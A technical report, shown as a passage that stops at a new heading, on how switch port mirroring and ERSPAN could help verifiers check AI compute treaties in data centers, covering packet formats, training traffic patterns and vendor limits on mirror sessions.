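# Switch port mirroring and ERSPAN for verifying AI treaties in data centers

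## What would a treaty verifier want from a network switch?

Port mirroring is a function of Ethernet switches, which pass packets of data between the machines on a network. With mirroring turned on, a switch forwards each packet as usual and also sends a copy out of another port, where a recording device can collect it. Engineers often call the function SPAN (Switched Port Analyzer), after Cisco's name for it, and use it to trace faults and look for intruders. ERSPAN, a later variant, sends the copies across the network to a distant collector. Most data-center switches already have some form of mirroring, and an operator can turn it on with a few lines of configuration and no new cabling. This makes it an appealing way to check whether a country or company is keeping to an agreement on AI.

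### The agreement and its two parties

The *host* is the company or state that runs the monitored data center (called the "prover" in the research literature). The *verifier*, which could be a rival government or an international agency, checks whether the host keeps to the agreement. Suppose the agreement forbids training any model with more than a set amount of computation. The host declares what its accelerators, the chips that run AI computations, are working on. The verifier collects some of the traffic between the accelerators and looks for anything the declarations do not explain. If the host has declared a chatbot service but the traffic has the pattern of a training run, the verifier has grounds for questions.

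A verifier can use network traffic to check only part of what such an agreement would cover. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, name two violations that a verifier would have to detect: unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers. Copied network traffic can't help find a secret data center, because the verifier has no collector there. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, give the verifier three tasks: confirming that declared work is what the host says it is, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centers exist. They assign network monitoring to the first two. They consider only large-scale use, meaning thousands of AI chips running for multiple months, which makes the verifier's job much easier because a violation of that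 size must keep producing traffic for months.

All of this is a proposal for an agreement that no government has signed. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that neither measure includes any means of enforcement or verification, and classes both as confidence-building rather than arms control.

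Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, a date given in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included that understanding, and that Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Six companies signed a White House accord in September that asks them for internal controls and independent audits, but IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes it as a one-page document without enforceable requirements. Neither the Shenzhen understanding nor the White House accord gives anyone the right to inspect a data center's network.

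### The networks of an AI cluster

An AI data center has several networks that carry vastly different amounts of traffic. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by nacicankaya last updated in April 2026, gives the fullest description of them from a verifier's point of view.

The fastest links are the shortest. Within a server or rack, Nvidia's accelerators communicate over NVLink, a proprietary connection that usually runs on copper. An NVL72 system joins 72 accelerators in one rack this way. Traffic at this level reaches terabytes per second.

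The network between racks is called the scale-out or back-end network. In this report, *AI fabric* means the high-speed network that joins accelerators in different servers or racks so that they can work on one job. The two main kinds are Ethernet with RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet), a protocol that moves data directly from one server's memory to another's without occupying their processors, and InfiniBand, a separate technology with its own switches. Baker and colleagues put the bandwidth at this level on the order of 100 gigabytes per second for each point that a verifier might monitor.

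A storage network connects the servers to the file systems that hold training data and saved models. A verifier who watches it can learn which datasets the accelerators read, and when they load a model or save a checkpoint (a snapshot of a model partway through training). Storage traffic has its own switches in some data centers and shares them with management traffic in others.

The connection to the outside world carries users' prompts, the model's replies and the commands of the host's engineers, which add up to surprisingly little data. In nacicankaya's example, a unit of 256 Nvidia GPUs serving a language model produces about 385,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second. Each token takes up about 250 bytes once the software has packaged it for delivery, so the total is about 96 megabytes, or 0.77 gigabits, per second. A single 400-gigabit port on the AI fabric can carry about 500 times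 as much.

These networks form a hierarchy, and a copy taken at one level contains only the traffic that reaches that level. Traffic between two accelerators in the same rack, for example, never appears on the switches between racks. A single pod of Google's TPU accelerators can contain more than 9,000 chips that communicate without traffic having to leave the pod, and nacicankaya concludes that a whole frontier training run could finish without any of its traffic crossing a monitor placed between pods.

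### Why training makes accelerators talk in step

Training a large model repeats one step many thousands of times. In data parallelism, a common arrangement, many accelerators or groups of accelerators each hold a copy of the model and work on different examples. Each accelerator or group uses its examples to compute a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. All copies must then make the same change, or they would gradually become different models.

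The operation that keeps them together is the *all-reduce*, by which accelerators sum their gradients and all receive the result. If four accelerators hold the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 for some parameter, then after the all-reduce each of them holds 10. In the simplest form of training, with N copies, gradients g₁ to g_N and a step size η, every copy updates its parameters w by the same rule:

w_new = w_old − (η / N) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

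No copy can apply this rule until the gradients of all the others have been added to the sum. The accelerators therefore compute at the same time and send at the same time, and one slow accelerator delays the rest. Engineers overlap some of the sending with the computing, which smooths the bursts of traffic but rarely removes them. For a model of 70 billion parameters, at two bytes per value, one gradient is 140 gigabytes, and every copy of the model produces a new one at each step.

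*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) bases much of its case on a difference between how training and inference use the network. Large-scale training links thousands of chips that must share gradients. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, runs efficiently on groups of dozens to a few hundred tightly linked chips, and only tokens have to pass between groups. A forbidden training run would therefore be hardest to disguise as something else on the AI fabric.

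A host could still make its training traffic look more like inference by slowing the training down. Scher and Thiergart think a cost of around 20 percent would be within the budget of the states they have in mind. They also warn that advances in distributed training, which spreads one run over many loosely connected sites, may shrink the traffic difference this approach depends on.

### Proposals for copying the traffic

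Traffic on a link can be copied either by the switch at the end of the link, using port mirroring, or by a device fitted on the cable. The place where the copying happens is called a *capture point*. On optical fiber, the device can be an *optical splitter*, a passive part that diverts some of the light to a monitor without help from the switch. On copper, the device has to read the electrical signal and send it on again. The choice matters in practice because the host owns and configures the switch, whereas the verifier could supply the device on the cable, or at least take it apart before it is used.

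Baker and colleagues consider capturing traffic either at individual chips or at the level of servers and above. Monitoring chips would reveal the most, but it would require modifying proprietary parts that work at the edge of what is technically possible. At the higher level, they name network interface cards, InfiniBand connections and network switches as candidates. These are slower, more modular and more openly specified, but they would reveal less. They estimate that traffic at one capture point would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, depending on the level, so they suggest logging random samples.

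In outline, their protocol starts with both parties vetting the monitoring devices, which log random samples of what goes into and out of the accelerators, including the small programs (kernels) that the accelerators execute. Inspections and cameras guard against connections that bypass the monitors. The verifier re-runs some of the sampled kernels on secure computers that both sides accept, to confirm that the kernels do what the host claims, and then checks whether all the logged data fit the declared program. Baker and colleagues call that final check an unsolved problem. It also requires readable traffic, so if the accelerators encrypt what they exchange, the host has to disclose the keys under controlled conditions or leave the encryption off.

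A verifier that only samples traffic can still be likely to catch forbidden work. If forbidden work accounts for 5 percent of the moments that a verifier might sample, the chance that 100 independent random samples all miss it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. This calculation assumes that the verifier would recognize the work on seeing it, and that the host can neither predict the samples nor influence which packets go missing. Much of the difficulty with switch mirroring is in satisfying the last assumption.

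Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of many mechanisms, and those that involve the network do well. A cap on bandwidth does best, with a rating of "high" and less than a year of development. The host arranges its chips in pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and connections to the outside too slow for gradients. Activity signatures get the same rating, with less than two years of development. For these, an inspector with temporary access to the code records the power draw and network activity of approved work, and later readings have to match that baseline. Secure processors mounted beside the AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures (FlexHEG, for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees) get "medium" and two to five years. These ratings are little guide to the feasibility of copying packets, however, because neither network mechanism requires a faithful record of what the packets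 contained. An inspector can confirm a bandwidth cap by looking at the equipment and leaving a camera behind, and a signature needs only measurements of how much traffic flows.

To get such a record, nacicankaya favors devices on the cable, a "bump in the wire" that would disrupt less than replacing network equipment. Each device would timestamp and sign what it captures and pass the verifier only packet headers and hashes, short fingerprints from which nobody can reconstruct the data. The host would keep the contents and produce them for secure examination when challenged. As a way around the problem with copper, nacicankaya also considers copying inside a switch with a "tapswitch", in which the switch chip would send sampled traffic to a monitoring interface. For a chip such as Nvidia's NVSwitch, that would require custom silicon and the manufacturer's cooperation.

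These proposals barely discuss ordinary port mirroring. Baker and colleagues list switches among the things one might tap, but don't discuss the copying function that many switches already have. nacicankaya discusses a switch chip that would have to be redesigned, whereas an operator could turn on mirroring in an existing Ethernet switch right away. Scher and Thiergart want readings of network activity but don't specify how to obtain them. Perhaps specialists consider it obvious that a verifier cannot rely on the host's own switch. That may be true of mirroring by itself, but it doesn't settle how much a verifier could get from equipment already in place, or which additional checks would make the result believable.

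### Coverage, completeness and integrity

According to nacicankaya, a network tap must, among other things, let no traffic bypass it and capture traffic correctly, with nothing omitted, duplicated or forged. For mirroring, splitting these requirements into three tests is useful because a mirror can pass one and fail another.

*Coverage* is the set of links the verifier can see. Mirroring every switch between racks would still miss all NVLink traffic inside a rack, and mirroring only half of the switches would let the host run undeclared work on machines connected to the other half.

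*Completeness* means that every packet on a covered link produces a copy that reaches the collector. Missing copies do little harm if they are lost at random and the verifier knows how many are missing, because the rest are then a random sample. Losses do more harm if they are concentrated when the network is busiest. In a training cluster the busiest moments are the all-reduces, so the missing packets would be the ones that distinguish training from inference.

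The copy has *integrity* if the host cannot change packets, leave some out or invent others. With an optical splitter, the host would have to tamper with a physical part that the verifier can inspect and seal. With port mirroring, the host's administrators choose which traffic the switch copies and where the copies go, and they can change either setting in software.

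## How does a switch copy packets, and what does ERSPAN add?

An engineer turns on mirroring by creating a *mirror session*, which pairs traffic sources with a mirror destination. The *mirror destination* is the port, or the address reached through a port, to which the switch sends the copies. Nvidia's *SPAN and ERSPAN* shows that this takes four short commands in Cumulus Linux, an operating system for switches. They set the traffic direction, the source port and the destination, then apply the change. The switch chip does the copying. Cisco's *Guidelines And Limitations For Erspan*, part of the manual for its Nexus 7000 switches, notes that the switch's general-purpose processor is not involved. A chip supports only a few sessions at once.

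### One packet's path through the chip

Suppose that port 1 of a switch receives a packet containing part of a gradient, addressed to a server on port 2, and that a mirror session copies everything arriving on port 1 to port 3. Cisco's *Nexus 9000* (2022), a white paper on the mirroring of dropped packets, sets out the stages that the original goes through:

1. The MAC block (for "media access control"), which handles the link itself, receives the frame, meaning the packet in its Ethernet wrapping.
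2. A parser extracts the headers.
3. A lookup pipeline compares the headers with the switch's forwarding tables and chooses port 2.
4. A buffer block stores the frame until port 2 is free, or discards it if there is no room.
5. A policy block applies any rules that the operator has set for port 2.
6. A rewrite block updates the headers, for example with the Ethernet address of the next device on the route.
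7. The MAC block on port 2 transmits the frame.

*Comprehensive Verification of Packet Processing* (Wang, Pan and Appel, 2024) uses the manufacturer's documentation to describe how Intel's Tofino, a programmable switch chip, makes an ordinary copy of a packet. The input side of the chip reads the headers and attaches a session number to any packet that needs copying. The chip looks up that number in a table to find where to send the copy, and puts the copy in a separate queue called the mirror buffer.

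The original packet and its copy then share a single path into the part of the chip that stores and schedules packets. At most one packet can enter per clock tick, and a copy can enter only when no original needs the path. If there are too few free ticks, the chip loses copies, but it never loses an original at this point.

From there the copy is much like any other packet. It waits in the queue for port 3 while the original waits in the queue for port 2, and either may leave first. Wang and colleagues' formal proofs about the Tofino cover only a chip with no mirroring configured, so the account of mirroring comes from their reading of the documentation. Chips from other makers will differ in the details.

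### Ingress and egress mirroring

Ingress mirroring copies the packets that arrive on a port, and egress mirroring copies those that leave through it. Ingress mirroring on the servers' ports is enough to capture everything a group of servers send one another through one switch, because each packet arrives at the switch once. Mirroring both directions on those ports would copy each packet twice.

On many switches, an egress copy doesn't show what the switch actually sent. Extreme Networks' *Considerations for SLX 9150, SLX 9250, Extreme 8520, and Extreme 8720* explains that these models make the copy at the last stage of input processing, before the output side can change the packet. Nvidia describes similar behavior in Cumulus Linux, where an egress session copies the packet as it looked on arrival. The Tofino can also make a copy at the very end of output processing, so not every switch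 has this limitation. But a verifier who can't choose the switch model is better off with ingress mirroring, which copies packets as they arrive, as its name implies.

### SPAN, RSPAN and ERSPAN

*ERSPAN Support for Linux* (Tu and Rose, 2018) distinguishes three ways of getting copies to a collector. With basic SPAN, the collector usually plugs into the switch. With RSPAN (remote SPAN), the switch sends the copies over a VLAN, a labeled virtual network that shares cables with other traffic, so a collector attached to a different switch can receive them. RSPAN works only within one local network. ERSPAN (encapsulated remote SPAN) wraps each copy in a new IP packet addressed to the collector, so ordinary routers can forward it over any distance. SONiC, an open-source operating system for switches, has the same three options under the names local, remote and enhanced remote.

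ERSPAN is the obvious candidate for treaty verification because it lets many switches send copied packets to one collector, in a room or even a building that the verifier controls. An AI cluster can have hundreds of switches, and with basic SPAN the verifier would need a cable to each one, probably with a collector at the other end.

The copies must cross a network to reach the collector. In Cumulus Linux, they have to leave the switch through a front-panel port, the same kind that serves the accelerators, and can't use the switch's separate management port. A host that wants to keep the copies off its AI fabric therefore has to set aside front-panel ports and cable them to another network.

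The Linux kernel has been able to receive ERSPAN packets since version 4.14, so the collector can be an ordinary server. Linux can also generate them, so a packet in ERSPAN format doesn't prove that a switch made it. Tu and Rose present this ability to generate packets as a convenience for network engineers.

### The ERSPAN format

Foschiano, Ghosh and Mehta (2017), in *Cisco Systems' Encapsulated Remote Switch Port Analyzer (ERSPAN)*, describe the format in an Internet-Draft. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and they are valid for at most six months. This one expired in August 2017 and never became a standard. It covers three types of ERSPAN, of which Type II was the first that Cisco used widely. A Type II copy sent over IPv4 has these parts, in order:

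| Part | Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Ethernet header | 14 | Addresses for the next hop toward the collector |
| Outer IPv4 header | 20 | Addresses of the switch and the collector, priority, hop limit |
| GRE header | 8 | Protocol value, flags, sequence number |
| ERSPAN header | 8 | Session ID and details of the original frame |
| Mirrored frame | Varies | The original frame without its checksum |
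| New checksum | 4 | Covers everything above |

The headers in front of the mirrored frame total 14 + 20 + 8 + 8 = 50 bytes. The new checksum replaces the old one, so each copy is 50 bytes longer than its original. This adds 1.2 percent to a frame with 4,096 bytes of RoCE payload and 78 percent to the smallest Ethernet frame, 64 bytes.

Even 1.2 percent can push a copy over the network's maximum frame size if the host has set that maximum to just fit its largest packets. Nvidia's *Port Mirroring*, from the manual for its MLNX-OS switches, warns that the switch will cut such copies short. Nokia switches discard them. The packets at risk are the full-size ones, most of which carry gradients in a training cluster. Routers can't split the copies to make them fit, because ERSPAN sets the "don't fragment" flag in the outer IP header.

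The operator can also set the priority of the outer packet. Foschiano and colleagues suggest a high priority if the copies must get through a congested network, and a low one if losing some would do no harm. A host and a verifier might disagree about which case applies.

GRE (Generic Routing Encapsulation) is a method of carrying one kind of packet inside another. In ERSPAN Type II, the GRE header has a 32-bit sequence number that goes up by one with every copy in a session, so a collector can notice missing copies.

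The ERSPAN header that follows is 64 bits long. It starts with a 4-bit version number, then the original frame's VLAN number (12 bits) and class of service (3 bits). Two bits record how the frame carried its VLAN tag, and one bit records whether the switch cut the copy short. The session ID has 10 bits, enough for 1,024 values. The next 12 bits are unused, and the last 20 are an index for the port and direction from which the copy came. The index's meaning varies between switch models, so a collector needs the manufacturer's key to read it.

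Type III replaces this header with a 12-byte one, plus an optional 8 bytes for data that only certain switch models use. The most valuable addition is a 32-bit timestamp, which the switch attaches when it makes the copy. The header also has a dedicated bit for the direction of the traffic and two bits that can mark the original packet as damaged, too short or too long.

The timestamp's usefulness depends on its resolution. At the coarsest setting, 100 microseconds, a 400-gigabit port can send 5 megabytes, or more than a thousand large packets, before the timestamp changes. At 100 nanoseconds, it can send only 5,000 bytes, or about one large packet. A 32-bit count of 100-nanosecond units returns to zero roughly every seven minutes, and some switch models use the optional part of the header to extend it.

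| | Type I | Type II | Type III |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE protocol value | 0x88BE | 0x88BE | 0x22EB |
| Sequence number | None | 32 bits | 32 bits, if the flag for it is on |
| Session ID | None | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Timestamp | None | None | 32 bits, extendable |
| Bytes added over IPv4 | 38 | 50 | 54, or 62 with the optional part |

(The Type III totals assume a GRE header with a sequence number.)

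A Type I ERSPAN copy is the mirrored frame behind 38 bytes of Ethernet, IP and GRE headers (14 + 20 + 4). It has no ERSPAN header and no sequence number. Foschiano and colleagues begin with a general 8-byte GRE header that has room for a sequence number, so a reader could assume that all three types include one. But their diagram of Type I shows a 4-byte GRE header with the sequence flag set to zero.

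Nvidia's documented format for Cumulus Linux has the same layout: Ethernet header, IP header, GRE header, mirrored packet. Nvidia doesn't call it Type I, but its troubleshooting advice suggests that it is. Wireshark, a program for reading captured packets, may report an unknown ERSPAN version when it opens these copies, and Nvidia recommends the setting "Force to decode fake ERSPAN frame" to fix this. The error probably occurs because Wireshark tries to read the start of the mirrored frame as an ERSPAN header. A verifier who collects from these switches should expect no sequence number, session ID or timestamp.

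The outer IP addresses are the main clue to where a copy came from. Foschiano and colleagues write that the source address uniquely identifies the switch, but in Cumulus Linux the operator can set it to any address, including one that doesn't exist on the network. ERSPAN has no authentication or encryption of its own, though an operator can send the copies through an encrypted tunnel.

Other manufacturers implement ERSPAN differently. Arista switches can add a 32-bit key to the GRE header, which some Arista models use to carry data about the packet. Celestica, which sells switches that run SONiC, lets the operator choose the GRE protocol value. The Extreme models support only part of Type III, with no egress mirroring and no VLAN number or class of service in the header. If an agreement required only "ERSPAN", the host could send copies that nobody could count or put in order. The agreement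 would have to specify the type, and probably the switch models too.

### What the copy of a RoCE packet contains

Standard packet-analysis tools can often decode RoCE packets because the current version, RoCEv2, wraps each message in ordinary UDP and IP headers. *The Life of a Token* (2026) contrasts this with NVLink, which is hard to inspect at the packet level without special hardware.

The IP addresses in the mirrored frame identify the sending and receiving network cards. UDP destination port 4791 marks the packet as RoCEv2, and the source port can serve as a label for the flow, which switches use to spread traffic over several paths, according to Nvidia's *DOCA SDK Documentation*. Next comes the Base Transport Header, 12 bytes long. The source code in DPDK's *rte_ib.h*, part of an open-source toolkit for handling packets, lays out the fields that matter here:

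- The operation code (1 byte) gives the type of packet. *Packet Structure*, a page on a personal engineering site, lists send, remote write, remote read and acknowledgment as examples.
- The destination queue pair (3 bytes) identifies the connection on the receiving network card.
- The packet sequence number (3 bytes) counts the packets on a connection, which lets the receiver detect gaps. It is separate from ERSPAN's sequence number, which counts copies.

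Some operations add another header here, before the payload. The packet ends with a 4-byte checksum, according to a reply in *RoCEv2 specification*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. This checksum doesn't cover the fields that switches change along the way, so a verifier with a complete copy of the packet can still use it to detect accidental damage, even though ERSPAN has removed the Ethernet checksum. It does not protect against forgery, because anyone can compute a valid checksum.

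A packet with a 4,096-byte payload holds 2,048 numbers at two bytes each. The headers don't identify these numbers as gradients or show which model or layer they belong to. A verifier would need the host's description of the program to interpret them.

Packet headers alone can reveal a lot about a training run. In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe a system that finds faults on a large commercial training platform without access to the customers' software. Several of them work for Huawei Cloud, and they write that most such platforms already monitor their networks with tools such as ERSPAN. LLMPrism uses only each flow's addresses, start time, duration and size, and the switches it crossed.

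LLMPrism first groups accelerators that exchange traffic, assuming that accelerators in different jobs don't communicate. Switches can't see traffic inside a server, so one job may look like several separate groups. LLMPrism therefore merges groups that occupy the same set of servers. It then works out how each pair of accelerators shares the work. If the flows between them within a training step are all the same size, one is probably passing intermediate results to the other, as happens when a model's layers are split between machines. If the sizes vary, they are probably combining gradients. Each step ends with an exchange of gradients, so LLMPrism can also reconstruct the timing of the steps.

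Jiang and colleagues report that one minute of records was enough to correctly identify every training job and how its work was divided, and that the reconstructed timelines were accurate to within 0.3 percent. This is the best evidence that mirrored traffic can reveal training without anyone reading the payloads. However, the customers in these tests weren't trying to hide anything. The tests also relied on the platform's operator for a map of which accelerator sits in which server, which the host would supply under a treaty.

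### Filtering, truncation and sampling

An operator can reduce the volume of copied data by mirroring only some packets, keeping only the start of each one, or taking a sample.

To filter packets, the switch checks their headers against rules. In Cumulus Linux, a rule can select packets by IP address, protocol, TCP or UDP port number, TCP flags or the switch port they arrived on. A rule for UDP port 4791 would pick out RoCEv2. It would miss the older RoCEv1, which has no UDP header according to DPDK's *ethdev*, and any gradients that accelerators exchange over TCP. Filtering is therefore poorly suited to finding undeclared work, because whoever writes the rule has to know in advance what that work's network traffic looks like.

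Truncation keeps the first part of each packet and discards the rest. Cumulus Linux can keep from 4 to 4,088 bytes, in multiples of four. MLNX-OS cuts each packet to 64 bytes, including a 4-byte checksum, which leaves 60 bytes of the original. It does this before adding any headers needed to send the copy to the collector. For RoCEv2 over IPv4, the headers up to the end of the Base Transport Header take up 14 + 20 + 8 + 12 = 54 bytes, so they fit. Over IPv6, the IP header is 20 bytes longer, so the Base Transport Header starts at byte 63 and is lost entirely.

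Cisco's Nexus 7000 truncates each copy after encapsulating it, so the new headers count toward the size limit. Cisco's *Guidelines and Limitations for ERSPAN* recommends a limit of at least 144 bytes for this reason. The same limit can therefore produce copies of different lengths on different switches. Truncated copies are enough for a method like LLMPrism, but not for Baker and colleagues' plan to re-run sampled computations, which needs the payloads.

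Sampling copies one packet in N. Arista describes its version both as a 1/N chance for each packet and as one packet out of every N, which are slightly different. *spectrum span*, the Linux driver code for Nvidia's Spectrum switch chips, has a setting for the sampling probability. Wang and colleagues' example program for the Tofino instead uses a counter to report selected header fields from every 1,024th packet, and they formally proved that it does this correctly. A verifier should prefer random selection, because a host that knew the counter's value could in principle time its traffic so that the packets it wanted to hide were never sampled.

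Even sparse sampling would catch large transfers. If a switch copies one packet in 1,024, a flow of 1,000 packets has a 38 percent chance of leaving no copy, because (1023/1024)^1000 ≈ 0.38. For a flow of 10,000 packets, the chance is about 0.006 percent. The 140-gigabyte gradient of a 70-billion-parameter model fills about 34 million packets, which would leave some 33,000 copies spread over the switches that carried it. However, these copies would be scattered fragments, and a verifier needs a computation's complete inputs and outputs to re-run it. For that purpose, the verifier would do better to record every packet during a few short, randomly chosen periods.

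### Where the copy and the original differ

Egress copies often have out-of-date headers. On the Extreme models, the VLAN number and the time-to-live field (a count that each router lowers by one) can differ from those in the packet that left the switch. In Cumulus Linux, the copy keeps the Ethernet addresses the packet arrived with. The payload is unaffected, but a verifier who compares copies from two switches has to ignore these fields, or the same packet will look like two different packets.

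Some copies are of packets that never reached the next device. The Extreme models can drop the original packet after making an egress copy. The Tofino's design allows the same for ingress copies, because the chip makes the copy before checking whether it has room to store the original. If the sender then retransmits, the collector receives the same data twice, and a verifier who counts both copies will overestimate how much data the accelerators exchanged.

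Some switches can mirror dropped packets separately, which would help correct the count. Cisco's white paper describes this feature for its Nexus 9000 switches. Only the newest series it covers, the GX2, copies every packet it drops for lack of buffer space. The older GX series misses the first packet it drops from a flow, then copies the rest of that flow, including packets it doesn't drop. Both series copy only the first 624 bytes of each packet.

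Mirroring may also miss traffic that the switch itself generates. The Extreme models can't make egress copies of frames from the switch's own processor, such as the reply to a test message. This matters little for finding gradients, which come from servers.

A copy also reaches the collector later than the original crossed the switch, because it waits in a separate queue and, with ERSPAN, crosses other network equipment. Copies from different switches may therefore arrive in a different order from their originals. Type III timestamps solve this if the switches' clocks agree. With Types I and II, the collector can only record when each copy arrived, using its own clock.

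Of the traffic that mirroring misses, pause frames matter most in an AI fabric. A port that is running out of buffer space can send its neighbor a pause frame, which makes the neighbor stop transmitting briefly. RoCE networks commonly rely on pause frames because RoCE performs badly when packets are lost. The MAC block creates and consumes these frames at the edge of the chip, so they never reach the stage that copies packets. Cisco gives the same explanation for storage traffic on the Nexus 7000, and MLNX-OS mirrors other control traffic but not pause frames. A verifier who sees a link fall silent can't tell from the copies whether the accelerators were computing or pause frames had stopped them from transmitting. A switch can mirror RoCE's other congestion signal, a notification packet with operation code 0x81, because it is an ordinary RoCE packet.

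## How much of a switch's traffic can be mirrored at once?

A verifier can copy only as much traffic from one switch as its mirror destinations can carry. The chip supports only a few destinations, and each can take copies only as fast as its port can transmit them. The number of source ports is rarely a problem. Nvidia sets no limit on it in MLNX-OS, and an example in Nvidia's Cumulus Linux manual mirrors every port of a 54-port switch to a single port. At busy times, that port could carry only a small fraction of the copies, and the switch would discard the rest.

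### How many destinations the manufacturers allow

Some manufacturers state the limit in sessions and others in destinations. On Extreme Networks' switches the two limits are equivalent, because each distinct destination uses one hardware session. Other switch functions often need the same hardware, so the number available for mirroring can be lower than the stated limit.

On Nvidia's Spectrum-2 and later chips, the limit on mirroring destinations depends on how the switch updates its packet-filtering rules. Cumulus Linux supports four destinations in atomic mode, which keeps space free so that new rules can take effect without interrupting traffic, and eight in non-atomic mode. A verifier might want records of packets that the switch drops for lack of buffer space, to correct its traffic counts, but monitoring those packets uses up one destination.

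Many Ethernet AI clusters use switches built on Broadcom's Tomahawk chips. Juniper's *QFX5240 Line of Switches*, a 2025 data sheet, describes a switch with a Tomahawk 5 chip and 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second. According to Juniper's *Port Mirroring and Analyzers*, the QFX5240 supports seven mirroring sessions, of which at most four can copy arriving packets and at most three departing ones. Arista's *7060X6 Series 800G Data Center Switches* lists a model with the same number of ports, maximum packet rate and buffer size (165 megabytes), which suggests it uses the same chip. Yet Arista supports only four sessions on it, so the limit probably depends on the manufacturer's software as well as the chip.

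Faster chips haven't brought more mirroring sessions. Arista's *7060XE7 Series 1600G Data Center Switches*, from June 2026, covers models that handle 102.4 terabits per second, the capacity of Broadcom's Tomahawk 6. These models have twice the bandwidth of the 7060X6 but still support four sessions. One version has 128 ports of 800 gigabits per second. Four of those ports could carry full copies of about 3 percent of the traffic the other 124 can receive, compared with about 7 percent on the 64-port model.

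Cisco's Nexus 9000 switches with Cloud Scale chips can run up to four mirroring sessions per chip or forwarding engine, according to Cisco's *Nexus 9000 Cloud Scale ASIC NX-OS SPAN-to-CPU Procedure*. A switch with several chips can therefore run more in total, but a busy chip can't necessarily use another chip's sessions. SONiC runs on chips from several makers, so its limit depends on the chip.

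A switch can have far more hardware sessions than it can use for mirroring. Extreme Networks' *Considerations for SLX 9540 and SLX 9640 devices* lists fifteen sessions for these models, the most of any switch here, but other functions take twelve, leaving three for mirroring. The company's *Considerations for SLX 9740/Extreme 8820 devices* lists four sessions for those models, but other functions take one, which also leaves three.

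| Switches | Sessions or destinations | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Cumulus Linux, Spectrum-2 and later | 4 or 8, depending on mode | Drop monitoring uses one |
| Nvidia, Cumulus Linux, first Spectrum chip | 1 or 3, depending on mode | Drop monitoring uses one |
| Nvidia, MLNX-OS, Spectrum-2 | 8 | Drop monitoring uses one |
| Juniper QFX5240 (Tomahawk 5) | 7 | At most 4 for arriving packets, 3 for departing |
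| Juniper QFX5230-64CD (Tomahawk 4) | 8 | At most 5 for arriving packets, 3 for departing |
| Juniper QFX5100, 5110, 5120, 5200, 5210 | 4 | At most 3 for departing packets |
| Arista 7060X6 (51.2 Tb/s) | 4 | None listed |
| Arista 7060XE7 (102.4 Tb/s) | 4 | None listed |
| Cisco Nexus 9000 Cloud Scale | 4 per chip | If three copy both directions, the fourth can copy only arriving packets |
| Extreme Networks SLX 9150, 9250, 8520, 8720 | 4 | Other functions take 2, and application telemetry takes another |
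| Extreme Networks SLX 9740, 8820 | 4 | Another function takes 1 |
| Extreme Networks SLX 9540, 9640 | 15 | Other functions take 12; no ERSPAN |

Some switches can send a session's mirrored traffic to several ports. Juniper says the QFX5100 and QFX5200 can mirror to a bundle of up to eight ports that act as one link. If current AI switches allowed this, a few sessions could use many ports. Bundles may help less with ERSPAN, because the copies in one session usually share the same outer IP addresses. A switch that chooses a link by those addresses would send all the copies over the same link.

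Arista's software also allows several destinations in one session. If each receives the same copies, the host and the verifier could keep separate records, but they couldn't copy any more traffic.

A switch can also mirror traffic to its own processor, which saves a port. But Cisco limits this traffic to 50 kilobits per second by default to protect the processor. That is about one and a half full-size RoCE packets per second, which is enough to find a fault but far too little to monitor a training run.

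### A worked example with 64 ports

Suppose a switch has 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second and allows eight mirror destinations, the most available for mirroring on any switch in the table. The eight destination ports can transmit 6.4 terabits of copies per second. The other 56 ports can receive 44.8 terabits per second, so at full load the switch can copy about 14 percent of the arriving traffic in full. With four destinations, it can transmit 3.2 terabits of copies per second and receive 48 terabits on the other ports, so it can copy about 7 percent.

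More generally, if m ports carry copies, the copies of everything fit only if

m ≥ (64 − m) · u · r

where u is the average load on the monitored ports, from 0 to 1, and r is the size of a copy relative to its original. For whole copies at full load, u and r are both 1, so m has to be 32. Half the switch would do nothing but carry copies, and it would need four times as many destinations as the most generous limit allows. ERSPAN's extra headers raise the number to 33.

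By the same formula, eight ports would be enough for whole copies only if the average load stayed below 14 percent. The copies have to fit at each moment, so a low hourly average isn't enough. An AI fabric might average less than 14 percent over an hour, since accelerators spend part of each step computing, but accelerators in a training run tend to send at the same time.

One option for a verifier who accepts incomplete coverage is to sample packets at random from every port. At full load, eight destinations could carry one packet in eight, and four could carry one in sixteen. Sampling gives good estimates of who sends how much to whom, but it leaves gaps in every message. Some Juniper switches can partly remedy this with a "run-length" setting that copies a number of consecutive packets after each sampled one, according to *TAP Aggregation for Network Observability* (Hamidi, 2025), an article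 for Juniper's user community.

The other way is to record a few ports completely, then move on to others. This suits Baker and colleagues' plan to re-run sampled computations. Recording both directions of an 800-gigabit port takes two destinations, so eight destinations can cover four ports at a time, and the verifier would need 14 turns to cover all 56. With hour-long turns, the verifier would have a complete hour of traffic from every port after 14 hours, which is quick compared with a violation that lasts for months. MLNX-OS can send a port's two directions to different sessions, but Cumulus Linux doesn't let one source use two destinations, which may rule out this method with Cumulus Linux.

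### Copying only the headers

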